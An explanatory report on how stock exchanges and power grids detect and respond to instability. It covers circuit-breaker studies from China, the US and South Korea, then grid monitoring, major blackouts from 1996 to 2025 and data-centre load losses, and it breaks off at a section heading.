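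### Studies of the Chinese halts

China allows such a comparison because its rule took effect and was withdrawn within a week. Jian and colleagues examined minute-by-minute stock index futures data from the ten trading days before the rule and the four days it was in force. They looked for jumps, which are sudden price moves too large for the current level of volatility to explain.

The study found 13 jumps in the main futures contract in 2,700 minutes without the rule (0.48% of minutes) and ten in 624 minutes with it (1.60%). The average jump was 0.08% without the rule and 0.21% with it. With the rule in force, jumps became more likely as the index approached the threshold for a halt. In a control period without the rule, when the index moved far enough that it would have triggered a halt, the distance to the threshold had no significant effect on the likelihood of a jump.

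However, Jian and colleagues found the magnet effect only in price jumps, not in the two measures that earlier researchers had mostly studied. As the futures price approached the threshold, it was no more likely to fall from one minute to the next, and ordinary volatility stayed about the same.

The order data suggest why. Average trading rose from 52 to 81 contracts a minute, while the number of contracts on offer at the best prices hardly changed, so about as many waiting orders had to absorb more trading.

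*Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets* (Xiang and Lu, 2023) found that prices were more likely to keep falling near the threshold. The study used more than 30 million observations of trades in individual shares and allowed for the tendency of falling prices to keep falling. The 7% closure had a larger effect than the 5% halt, which fits Chen and colleagues' explanation well, since a longer halt traps investors for longer. Risky and hard-to-sell shares were affected most.

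Buyers seem to have hurried too. Chinese shares have individual price limits, and a few reached their upper limit as the market collapsed. Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, found that these shares rose towards their limits faster when a market-wide halt was near. By one measure, the effect was six times as strong once the index came within three points of the threshold. General panic would not explain a rush to buy, although the finding is based on few shares.

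The contrary evidence comes from an analysis of 2015 prices, which found that the index was no more likely to move on to 7% once it had passed 5%. But the circuit breaker did not exist in 2015, so traders had no reason to sell ahead of a halt, and the analysis cannot show that the rule was harmless. If anything, its finding that a 5% fall does not normally lead to a 7% fall makes the two days in January look more unusual.

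All of these studies share a weakness that more data cannot fix. The thirty million trades surround only four halts on two days, and whatever else worried investors on those days affected every share at once. The Chinese evidence makes a magnet effect likely under that particular rule, but we can infer much less from it about a rule with wider thresholds.

Kim, Suardi and Zhao concluded in *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to calm the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

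### The American halts of 1997, 2015 and 2020

The United States had a similar experience 18 years before China did. On 27 October 1997, the Dow Jones index fell 350 points, or 4.54%, and trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. for half an hour. By 3:30, 24 minutes after trading resumed, the Dow was down 550 points, or about 7.1% from the previous close, and the market closed for the day. In percentage terms, the two American thresholds were almost the same as the ones China later chose. The market steadied the next day, and regulators replaced the point thresholds with much larger percentage thresholds.

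#### Pauses in single securities

Halting shares one at a time causes a different problem. After the Flash Crash, US regulators developed Limit Up-Limit Down, which keeps each share's price within a moving band and pauses trading in the share for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band. On the morning of 24 August 2015, share prices plunged at the open, and the system paused trading almost 1,300 times in several hundred shares and funds. The S&P 500 did not fall by the 7% needed to trigger a market-wide halt, so the market as a whole stayed open.

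The pauses did particular harm to exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying one and selling the other. If two of a fund's ten equal holdings are paused, and each might reopen 10% higher or lower, the basket's value is uncertain by up to 2% either way. The dealer cannot sell the paused shares to limit this risk, so he or she bids less for the fund or stops bidding. That morning some funds traded far below the value of their holdings, and the low prices set off further pauses in the funds.

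Each pause followed its rule, but the pauses caused problems by affecting each other. A market-wide halt avoids this because the fund and its holdings stop and restart together.

#### March 2020

The current market-wide rule first stopped trading on 9 March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, and did so again on 12, 16 and 18 March. Each halt came after the S&P 500 had fallen 7%, and the fall did not reach 13% on any of those days. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the open.

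A working group of exchanges and other market participants reported to the SEC in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and had calmed the market without doing harm. It recommended keeping the thresholds and the 15-minute length. Optiver, a trading firm, writes in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that coordination between exchanges worked exceptionally well during the main session, but it wants changes to the rules for overnight trading and for the moments just after the open.

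The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, reached a similar conclusion from detailed trading data. Its *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* reports that selling pressure eased and share prices steadied after trading resumed. The researchers also found that traders held back from aggressive orders just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect.

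Hui Chen, who led the work on the model, interpreted the same month differently. Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared the threshold, and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts. The two readings are partly compatible. If trading was orderly before the halts, the calm afterwards cannot be credited to the circuit breaker. The federation and most of the working group also represent firms that run the halts or helped to design them. However, the American halts did not lead to a second threshold within minutes, as China's did. The gap of six percentage points between the first and second levels gave sellers much less reason to hurry.

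### South Korea's ten halts in 2026

The Korea Exchange used its circuit breaker six times between 2000 and the end of 2025, and ten times in 2026 up to 6 November. The first two halts of 2026, on 4 and 9 March, followed the crisis between the United States and Iran and a jump in oil prices. Three came in June and four in July, mostly during sell-offs in technology shares.

The exchange also has a milder measure, the sidecar, which suspends computerised "program" orders for five minutes when the main futures contract moves 5% and stays there for a minute. Ordinary orders and futures trading continue. By 23 September the exchange had used it 49 times on the main market, compared with 26 times in the crisis year of 2008 (Im, 2026, *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*).

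The sidecar sometimes works as an early warning of a full halt. On 26 June it started at 11:12 a.m. and the circuit breaker followed at 12:10 p.m., as Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026) reports. Fifty-eight minutes is long enough to telephone clients about margin. As a predictor, though, the sidecar has a poor record. Even if one had preceded every full halt up to September, about 40 of the 49 would have had no halt after them. (Some of the 49 followed sharp rises, which cannot lead to one.)

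#### What officials and researchers make of them

Critics of the sidecar argue that a five-minute suspension cannot change investors' minds, that orders pile up while it lasts, and that traders rush to act before it begins. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports these objections and quotes a market official who said frequent use has weakened the measure. On 28 and 29 July, the sidecar took effect early in the day, and prices kept falling until the exchange halted the whole market. Shin Se-don, an emeritus professor of economics, defended the system, arguing that the market had overheated and some correction was inevitable.

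The Korea Exchange also defends the sidecar. According to Park (2026), reporting for the South Korean news site Newsway, the exchange says the measure exists to stop shocks passing from futures to shares, and that it is willing to improve the rules but not to abolish them yet.

Stock market researchers have paid more attention to why the falls were so large. In Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026), analysts blame margin calls and funds that use borrowing to multiply the daily return on a single company's shares. Such funds tied to the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix went on sale on 27 May, and five of the year's first seven halts came after that date.

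Such a fund has to sell after a fall. If it doubles the daily return and investors have put in 100 million won, it has 200 million won of exposure to the shares. A 10% fall reduces the exposure to 180 million and the investors' money to 80 million. The fund now needs only 160 million of exposure, so it sells 20 million. Other funds following the same formula sell at the same time.

The government acted on this explanation. On 16 July, the Financial Services Commission announced in *Financial Authorities Prepare and Announce Measures on Single-Stock Leveraged Products* (2026) that it would suspend new listings of these funds and ban advertising for them. It also raised the minimum deposit for investors from 10 million to 30 million won, payable only in cash from August. The measures did not change the circuit breaker's thresholds. After two more halts in late July, there were none until November.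 This is encouraging but hard to credit to the new rules, since the March halts happened before the funds existed and the news may have improved.

The index rose on the next trading day after nine of the first 12 halts, a record that supporters of halts used to cite. A rebound doesn't prove that the halt helped, because a fall that had gone too far would tend to reverse anyway. The pattern also weakened. The index lost another 5.4% the day after the 7 July halt. When trading stopped on 6 November, it was about 45% below its closing level of 25 June. Five further halts between those dates had interrupted the decline for 20 minutes each.

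#### 5 and 6 November

On Thursday 5 November, US technology shares fell sharply because investors feared that the result of the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5%, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). The S&P 500 did not fall by the 7% that triggers the American circuit breaker, so the market stayed open.

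South Korea's market opened at 9:00 the next morning. The exchange halted trading at 9:03, with the index down more than 8%, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Samsung Electronics was down about 10% and SK hynix nearly 12%.

The American threshold is one percentage point lower than the South Korean one, so a stricter South Korean rule does not explain why only South Korea halted trading. South Korea's index depends heavily on two chipmakers. South Korean investors also had to react to a full day of American news at once, whereas Americans had spread their selling over a session.

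This 20-minute halt probably didn't give anybody useful extra time. Wall Street had closed at 6 a.m. Seoul time, three hours before the South Korean market opened. Brokers could have used those hours to warn clients, even though they didn't know how far South Korean shares would fall.

The exchange used the sidecar, the milder measure, after the full halt. It cannot use a sidecar in the first five minutes of trading (Digital Today, 2026). Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) puts that day's sidecar at 9:34, 31 minutes after the full halt and shortly after trading had resumed.

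### Halts that depend on volatility

A fixed threshold becomes much easier to reach when a market grows more volatile. The formula for the magnet effect also gives the chance that an index will be 8% below its previous close at some point in a day, if prices move randomly:

| Typical daily move | Chance of an 8% fall during a day | Average time between halts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.006% | 63 years |
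| 3% | 0.8% | About 6 months |
| 4% | 4.6% | About 1 month |

Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve allows, so the first row is too optimistic. But the table shows how the same rule could go from almost never being used to operating every month. Chen therefore recommends setting the threshold in proportion to a market's normal volatility, with wider limits in a country like China than in the United States.

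Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, propose that volatility rather than price should trigger the halt. In their model, a price threshold produces a magnet effect because investors' expectation of a halt feeds back into the price. Volatility rises less before a halt when the threshold is a set level of volatility. One advantage is that there is then no particular price at which investors will be locked in.

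The proposal is a first step, and the evidence for it is theoretical. Traders could learn to anticipate a volatility trigger too, and their rush to trade would itself raise volatility. Volatility also takes time to estimate. With 30 one-minute price changes, the estimate is typically off by about 13%, and with three it is off by about 40%. On 6 November, the Korea Exchange's index was 8% down after only three minutes of trading, so a volatility trigger would have had to rely on earlier data or wait.

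A halt is also more useful against some kinds of selling than others. *Circuit breakers and market runs* models some investors who sell because they need cash now, and others who sell early because they fear they will need it later, when buyers may be scarce. A halt prevents a wasteful run when it stops the second group, but does real harm when it stops the first. Because the exchange cannot tell the two groups' orders apart, the best threshold for a halt depends on which kind of selling is more likely.

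Hong Kong uses a compromise for single shares. When a major share moves too far from its price five minutes earlier, trading continues for five minutes within a fixed price band. Investors who need cash can still sell if someone will buy within the band, which should weaken the motive to rush to sell. But if the fair price has fallen below the band, few people will buy, and the effect is close to a halt.

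Chen would prefer regulators to look for direct evidence that trading has become disorderly rather than rely on price alone. One possible sign is a drop in the number of waiting buy orders, and an alarm based on this number would have sounded in the Flash Crash before the five-second pause. In the Chinese futures that Jian and colleagues studied, the supply of waiting orders showed no significant change as the halts approached, so the same alarm would probably not have sounded and the market would have stayed open.

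## Wide-area monitoring and automatic protection in power grids

A power grid cannot pause while people decide what to do, as an exchange can by halting trading for 20 minutes. Generation has to match demand at every moment because the grid itself stores almost no energy. Operators monitor the grid constantly, and automatic equipment responds to events too fast for them to handle.

### Three ways to watch a grid

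Control rooms receive readings from substations and power plants every few seconds through a telemetry system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). The readings include voltages, power flows and whether each circuit breaker is open or closed. An alarm program alerts the operators when a reading is outside preset limits.

Some of these readings are wrong, missing or taken a few seconds apart. Every few minutes, a program called a state estimator finds the voltages and flows that best fit the readings. Another program then simulates the loss of each important line and generator in turn and lists those whose loss would overload the rest of the grid. This is a small stress test with scenarios written in advance, but it starts from the grid's condition a few minutes ago instead of last year's accounts.

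Phasor measurement units (PMUs) typically report voltage and current 30 or 60 times a second. Satellite clocks synchronise them, so engineers can compare distant places at the same instant. The most useful comparison is the phase angle. Alternating voltage peaks slightly earlier at the end of a line that sends power than at the end that receives it, and engineers express this gap as an angle δ. If we ignore losses, the power on the line is

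P = (V₁ × V₂ / X) × sin δ

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends and X measures how strongly the line opposes alternating current. Suppose that two identical lines connect two regions and the angle is 20 degrees. If one line fails and the other has to carry all the power, X doubles, so sin δ must rise from 0.34 to 0.68 and the angle widens to 43 degrees. At 90 degrees the line is carrying the most it can, and a further push makes the two regions lose step with each other. The angle can therefore reveal strain while both voltages still look normal.

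### Protection without people

A relay measures current and voltage on a line or machine and signals a circuit breaker to open when it detects a short circuit. It uses only local readings and needs no instructions from the control room.

Under-frequency load shedding protects the balance between generation and demand. North American grids run at 60 hertz (cycles per second). When generation falls short, the generators' spinning rotors make up the difference from their own momentum, so they slow down and the frequency drops. Relays at substations then disconnect blocks of customers as the frequency falls to preset levels.

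Special protection schemes automatically disconnect preselected equipment when a specific event occurs. If a line carrying hydroelectric power fails, for example, a scheme might immediately disconnect some of the dams' generators to avoid overloading the remaining lines. Engineers use simulations to decide which events need a scheme. Each scheme therefore depends on a scenario drawn up in advance and does not respond to events that engineers did not plan for.

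| Layer | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Phasor measurement | 30 or 60 readings a second |
| Relay and circuit breaker | 0.05–0.1 seconds |
| Special protection scheme | A few tenths of a second |
| Under-frequency load shedding | A few tenths of a second after the frequency crosses the threshold |
| Control-room telemetry | One reading every 2–10 seconds |
| State estimate and simulated losses | Every 1–5 minutes |
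| Operators adjust generation or disconnect customers | Several minutes to half an hour |

### Load shedding in under a second

Suppose that a region with 10,000 MW of demand suddenly loses 2,000 MW of generation and cannot import more. The frequency initially falls, in Hz per second, at a rate of

60 × shortfall / (2 × H × S)

Here S is the generators' combined capacity, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their rotors could supply that capacity. If S is 10,000 MW and H is 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 1.5 Hz per second. The region's relays disconnect 1,000 MW of customers at 59.5 Hz and another 1,000 MW at 59.1 Hz, and each step takes 0.2 seconds:

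| Time after the loss | Frequency | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 seconds | 59.50 Hz | The first group of relays detects the fall |
| 0.53 seconds | 59.20 Hz | Breakers disconnect 1,000 MW, and the fall slows to 0.75 Hz per second |
| 0.67 seconds | 59.10 Hz | The second group detects the fall |
| 0.87 seconds | 58.95 Hz | Breakers disconnect another 1,000 MW, and the fall stops |

Without these steps, the frequency would reach 57.5 Hz after 1.67 seconds. If the remaining generators disconnect at that point to protect their turbines, blacking out the region, the lead time from the first signal is 1.33 seconds. Subtracting the machine's response time of 0.2 seconds leaves about 1.1 seconds of usable warning, most of which a person would need just to react.

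The example leaves out the extra power that the remaining generators would start to supply within a few seconds. With a smaller loss, that power might arrive before the frequency reached the second threshold, which is why engineers shed load in stages. Unlike a special protection scheme, load shedding works whatever caused the shortfall, but in this example it leaves a fifth of the region's demand without power.

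### The western blackout of 10 August 1996

Load shedding does not help against an instability that starts while generation and demand are nearly in balance. The grid of western North America failed in this way on the afternoon of August 10, 1996, when it split into four islands and 7.49 million customers lost power. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, reconstructed the failure for the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that runs much of the Pacific Northwest's transmission network.

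| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:42:37 | A major line carrying 1,300 MW sags close to a tree and trips, and smaller parallel lines load up to 115% of their limits |
| About five minutes later | A relay failure trips one parallel line, and another sags into a tree |
| 15:47:37 | Faulty protection starts to trip 13 generators at the McNary dam, and power begins to swing back and forth across the grid |
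| 15:48:52 | The lines to California trip, and the grid breaks up |

Power swings are normal after a disturbance and usually die away. Engineers describe how fast they do so by the damping ratio. A ratio of 5% shrinks each swing by about a quarter, zero leaves it unchanged, and a negative ratio makes each swing larger than the last. Kosterev and colleagues measured the damping from recordings, and their figures imply the following growth:

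| Period | Length of one swing | Damping | Growth per swing | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:47:50–15:48:05 | 3.8 seconds | About 0 | None | – |
| 15:48:05–15:48:20 | 4.1 seconds | −2.66% | 18% | 17 seconds |
| 15:48:42 to the break-up | 4.6 seconds | −7.62% | 62% | 7 seconds |

Calculating the damping in real time could have revealed by 15:48:05, 47 seconds before the break-up, that the swings were not dying away. That was too little time for a control room to agree on what to disconnect, but many times longer than an automatic scheme would have needed to act.

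The control-room telemetry was also too slow to show the swings properly. It took one reading every two seconds, which can only capture swings that last at least four seconds, and the first swings lasted 3.8 seconds. A PMU taking 30 readings a second would have recorded more than 100 during each swing.

Some automatic controls made the disturbance worse. When the McNary generators tripped, other dams increased their output to restore the frequency. Most of the extra power came from further up the Columbia River and travelled over lines already under strain, which lowered voltages further. The power on a direct-current link to California, which was designed to stay constant, then began to swing too, and the oscillation grew.

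#### What the planning model predicted

Kosterev and colleagues simulated the same sequence of events with the standard computer model that western utilities used for their studies. In the simulation, the swings died away and the grid stayed stable. Voltages did not sag, and the frequency fell by only 60% of the recorded amount.

The researchers made five corrections to the model. They added the dams' automatic response, a detailed version of the direct-current link, the voltage controls on the lower Columbia, and the electric motors in air conditioners and irrigation pumps. They also stopped the model's large steam plants from raising their output instantly. The corrected model gave a damping of −6.35% just before the break-up, close to the recorded −7.62%. But they had adjusted it to fit this one event, so the close fit does not show that it would predict the next one.

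A better list of scenarios would not have fixed this failure of scenario testing, because the simulation contained the right events and still produced the wrong result. Any special protection scheme that engineers designed with the same model would have contained the same error. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) describes how the western grid's coordinating council then began to require performance tests of power plants, with updates at least every five years, and used the results to check its models.

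### Critical slowing down in the 1996 recording

A warning signal that needs no model would be especially valuable here. Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth (2012), in *Predicting Critical Transitions From Time Series Synchrophasor Data*, looked for critical slowing down in about ten minutes of frequency measurements from Bonneville's territory. They digitized the printed charts in the official report on the blackout, then calculated autocorrelation and variance over a two-minute window.

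Both indicators rose significantly as the break-up approached. A formula converts them into an estimate of the time left. It was fitted to 100 simulated collapses of a small grid with three generators and worked well on 20 further simulations. Applied to the 1996 data, it would have predicted the blackout three minutes before the grid separated.

The indicators gave their warning at about 15:45:52, three minutes before the separation. This is a real improvement on the damping signal because it came before the McNary generators tripped and the large swings began. But the major line had already been out for more than three minutes, so all the data in the two-minute window came from a visibly damaged grid. The indicators may have been measuring the effects of that loss, which operators could already see. Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that sudden events such as a line trip can distort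 the indicators, and they suggest filtering out those events.

Operators usually need more than three minutes to redirect power flows, so the warning would have been of little or no use to them unless they had prepared a response in advance. An automatic scheme could have acted in that time, but only if its designers trusted the signal enough to let the scheme disconnect customers.

One blackout gives little reason to trust the method that much. The researchers did not test it on ordinary days, and they say that operators would need historical PMU data to set an alarm threshold. With one check a minute, even one false alarm per 1,000 checks would mean about ten a week. The simulations were also an easy test, because demand rose by 21–27% a minute until the grids collapsed.

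Later simulations partly supported the use of early-warning indicators. *Investigating early warning signs of oscillatory instability in simulated phasor measurements* (Ghanavati, Hines and Lakoba, 2013) found that the variance of voltage rose steadily as a small simulated grid approached growing oscillations like those of 1996. *Understanding Early Indicators of Critical Transitions in Power Systems From Autocorrelation Functions* (Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues, 2014) found that autocorrelation and variance often rise before a grid becomes unstable, but only in some cases strongly enough to be useful.

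### The blackout of 14 August 2003

In 1996 the decisive warning signal lasted less than a minute. In 2003 operators in Ohio had about an hour to act, but they did not know that their alarm system had stopped working. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) traced the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, a utility that served the Cleveland area. Its alarm program froze at 14:14. Control room screens still showed data, but no alarm sounded when a line failed, so the grid appeared to the operators to be running normally.

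Several people could have discovered the alarm failure sooner. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility telephoned about a line that had briefly tripped, and FirstEnergy's operators found no alarm for it. The company's computer staff learned that servers had failed and restarted them by 15:08, but they did not ask the control room whether the alarms worked again. The operators did not recognise the problem until about 15:42, almost an hour and a half after the alarm program froze.

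| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm program freezes |
| 15:05:41 | The first of three major lines touches a tree and trips |
| 15:32 | The second major line trips |
| 15:41 | The third major line trips |
| About 15:42 | Operators realise that the alarms are not working |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line trips, and the failure starts to spread beyond control |
| 16:13 | The cascade is largely over |

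The loss of the first major line was a clear signal an hour before the failure became unstoppable. Disconnecting customers using about 1,500 MW around Cleveland before the Sammis–Star line tripped would probably have prevented the wider blackout. Operators can disconnect customers within minutes, so a working alarm would have given them perhaps half an hour or more of usable warning. At 15:42 they still had 24 minutes, but they had to work out from telephone calls what had happened to their grid.

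The regional coordinator was supposed to provide a second check by monitoring FirstEnergy's grid from outside, but its state estimator did not work properly for most of the afternoon. The estimator lacked up-to-date information about lines that had gone out of service. An analyst had also switched off its automatic runs while fixing an earlier error and forgotten to switch them on again.

There had been slower warnings too. The task force's chapter on the *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* reports that a FirstEnergy operator was worried enough by low voltage to ask power plants for support at 13:13, an hour before the alarms failed. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the organisation that sets reliability rules for North American grids, attributes the blackout to what people and organisations decided or failed to do, rather than to the alarm program or the trees. That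 is fair, since people had let the trees grow too close to the lines. But a simple technical precaution would have helped, namely a test alarm sent every few minutes, with a separate warning if it failed to arrive.

#### How relays spread the failure

The Sammis–Star line had no short circuit when it tripped at 16:05:57. Its relay divided voltage by current. Both a short circuit and a severe overload lower the voltage and raise the current, so the ratio drops in either case.

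Suppose a line normally carries 1,000 amperes at 200,000 volts, a voltage-to-current ratio of 200 ohms, and its relay disconnects it if the ratio falls below 70 ohms. If neighbouring lines fail, the voltage may drop to 180,000 while the current rises to 3,000 amperes. The ratio is then 60 ohms, so the relay disconnects the line even though it is badly needed. Its power moves to other lines, whose relays may then disconnect them too.

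After the Sammis–Star line tripped, the failure spread through northern Ohio for about four and a half minutes. From 16:10:36 it spread through Michigan, New York and Ontario too quickly for any control room to intervene, and it was largely over by 16:13. More than 500 generating units shut down, many of them to prevent damage to their equipment.

### What phasor measurements have added

In 2003 the task force's investigators had to align recordings whose clocks were not synchronized. North American utilities have since installed PMUs across their grids, so engineers can now reconstruct a disturbance from readings timed to a common clock and compare it with their models' predictions. NASPI, the North American group that promotes the technology, considers PMU data ideal for this comparison and lists the 1996 blackout among several outages to which inaccurate models contributed.

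Phasor measurement units (PMUs) can show control-room operators weakly damped swings and widening phase angles as they happen. By 2004 Bonneville was also demonstrating a control system that combined phasor measurements from many stations and could trip equipment automatically, without needing to match the disturbance to an event on a list drawn up in advance.

These improvements are more relevant to 1996 than to 2003. FirstEnergy's ordinary telemetry was fast enough to show that three major lines had failed over 36 minutes, so the company did not need 30 readings a second. It lacked a working alarm. A separate PMU display might still have helped, since the angles across northern Ohio would have widened with each lost line, but only if somebody had been watching it.

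### Data centres that disconnect together

The protective equipment on which a grid's stability depends no longer belongs only to utilities. Data centres have their own, and on 10 July 2024 it removed about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid in Virginia without any request from the operators. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how this happened:

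1. At about 7 p.m. a lightning arrester failed and caused a short circuit on a transmission line. Relays cleared it in 42 milliseconds.
2. Many short circuits are temporary, so automatic equipment reconnects the line to see whether the problem has gone. This line was set to try three times from each end. The fault was permanent, so the grid suffered six short circuits in 82 seconds.
3. Each one briefly cut the voltage nearby to between 25% and 40% of normal. Data centres protect their computers from such dips by switching to batteries or other backup power.
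4. Some data centres also counted the dips. Three within a minute, a typical setting, moved them to backup power until a person switched them back.
5. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

Both sets of equipment worked as designed. The utility's relays cleared every fault correctly, and the data centres kept their computers running. The loss came mainly from the interaction between one machine that retried three times and another that disconnected after three dips, a clear case of an emergent interaction failure.

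Losing demand has the opposite effect to losing generation, so frequency and voltage rose. The frequency reached only 60.047 Hz and settled in about four minutes, but the voltage climbed to 7% above normal, so operators had to switch off equipment that supports it.

If we treat the first dip as the signal, the lead time was 16 seconds. The operators could not have used that time, even with faster sensors, because they did not expect the data centres to disconnect. Engineers who know about the counters can prevent this particular interaction by waiting more than a minute before the reconnection attempt that would cause the third dip. NERC therefore advised utilities to consider such loads when they configure automatic reconnection.

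A similar loss followed in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, a single line fault in northern Virginia caused a loss more than twice as large. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, 2,970 MW of data-centre demand disconnected first. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Demand across PJM's whole system fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, nearly 4%. Operators reduced generation and restored the balance within nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes that NERC allows.

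The second wave is more worrying than the total because it shows that one group of data centres can trigger another. The grid had enough spare capacity to absorb both waves this time. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer who designs power systems for data centres, blames the reuse of the same cautious settings from site to site, which makes thousands of devices respond to the same dip in the same way. Each setting made sense while data centres were too small to affect the grid.

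### Rules for staying connected

NERC issued recommendations in 2025, but later found that utilities generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads. On 4 May 2026 it issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, with seven "essential actions". Utilities had to report on their progress by 3 August, but faced no penalty for failing to act.

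Most of the actions are preparation. Utilities should find out how each data centre's protection is set, include it in their models, simulate the loss of many sites at once and test new sites before they open. The two actions that concern monitoring more directly are to install recorders that capture what a data centre does during a disturbance and to set up direct communication between control rooms and data centres. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that live monitoring has the smaller role because the drops in demand happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond.

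On 16 July, six days before the largest loss, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) said that voluntary timelines did not give enough certainty. The drafts that NERC (2026) published for comment cover modelling data, communications, and protection coordination. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that the drafts passed their final ballot in October and that NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November.

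The draft standards would apply to sites of 50 MW or more with high-voltage connections, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). In May, NERC was considering a 20 MW threshold. The higher threshold spares smaller companies some work, but 30 exempt sites of 40 MW with identical settings could still drop 1,200 MW of load at the same time.

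PJM expects NERC's first standards to leave out the most important requirement, a minimum ability to "ride through" a dip without disconnecting. NERC is likely to add it in 2027. Texas has had such a rule in force since 1 August 2026. On 16 November PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve its own version, which would take effect on 16 January 2027 and give existing data centres a year to comply. PJM maintains that the rule would have reduced the effects of the July loss if data centres had followed it.

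Riding through a dip lets the disturbance reach further into the building. Savalia warns that some sites would need design changes that take years, and that some existing equipment cannot ride through dips at all. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and expects to add up to 30,000 MW more by 2030.

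## The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Power plants in Spain disconnected because the voltage was too high, and the mainland grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within half a minute. More than 50 million people lost electricity, some for as long as 16 hours. In Virginia, the grid kept running after data centres disconnected because of a voltage dip.

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, which published its final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first on the continental grid to result from a chain of generator disconnections and rising voltages.

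The following times come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power swings back and forth about every 1.6 seconds, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | A slower swing, about every 5 seconds, runs between large areas of the European grid |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to climb at many points in Spain |
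| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz supplying 727 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, stops |

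The first large disconnection came about 30 minutes after the first oscillation and 57 seconds after the voltage began to rise. The last link to France failed 27 seconds later. According to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*, Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the panel's two leaders, put the point of no return at 12:33:18. The lead time was therefore 78 seconds from the start of the voltage rise and 21 seconds from the first large disconnection.

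### How reactive power affects voltage

Part of the power in an alternating-current grid flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing any work. Engineers call it reactive power and measure it in MVAr. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A generator can do either, but a shunt reactor, a large coil connected to the grid, can only absorb reactive power.

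A high-voltage line supplies and absorbs reactive power at the same time. The net amount it supplies is roughly

B × V² − X × I²

where V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are fixed properties of the line. A busy line absorbs more than it supplies, while a lightly loaded one supplies more than it absorbs. Voltages therefore tend to be high on sunny days, when rooftop solar panels meet much of the local demand and the long-distance lines carry less.

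### Damping the oscillations

The Spanish and French operators had good reason to act on the oscillations, because growing oscillations had broken up the western North American grid in 1996. Following a protocol they had agreed in advance, they reconnected lines inside Spain, reduced Spain's exports to France and set the direct-current link to carry a constant amount of power. Both oscillations died away.

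These measures also raised the voltage, because each line then carried less current. Suppose a line supplies 60 MVAr of reactive power and absorbs 80, for a net absorption of 20. If operators switch on an identical line beside it, each carries half the current and absorbs a quarter as much, or 20 MVAr. Together they supply 120 MVAr and absorb 40, for a net supply of 80. The grid has gained 100 MVAr, although customers use the same amount of electricity.

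The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) argues that operators should check established procedures for side effects as the grid changes. On the day, though, the measures seemed to have worked. At 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltages on the 400 kV network were below 420 kV, the normal upper limit in most of Europe.

EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, argues that the operators damped the oscillations without removing their cause, since the oscillations kept returning that morning. The expert panel later traced the one at 12:03 to unstable power electronics in one area of southern Spain. If operators had known the source, they might have been able to correct the problem there without changing how the lines were run.

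### Why each disconnection caused the next

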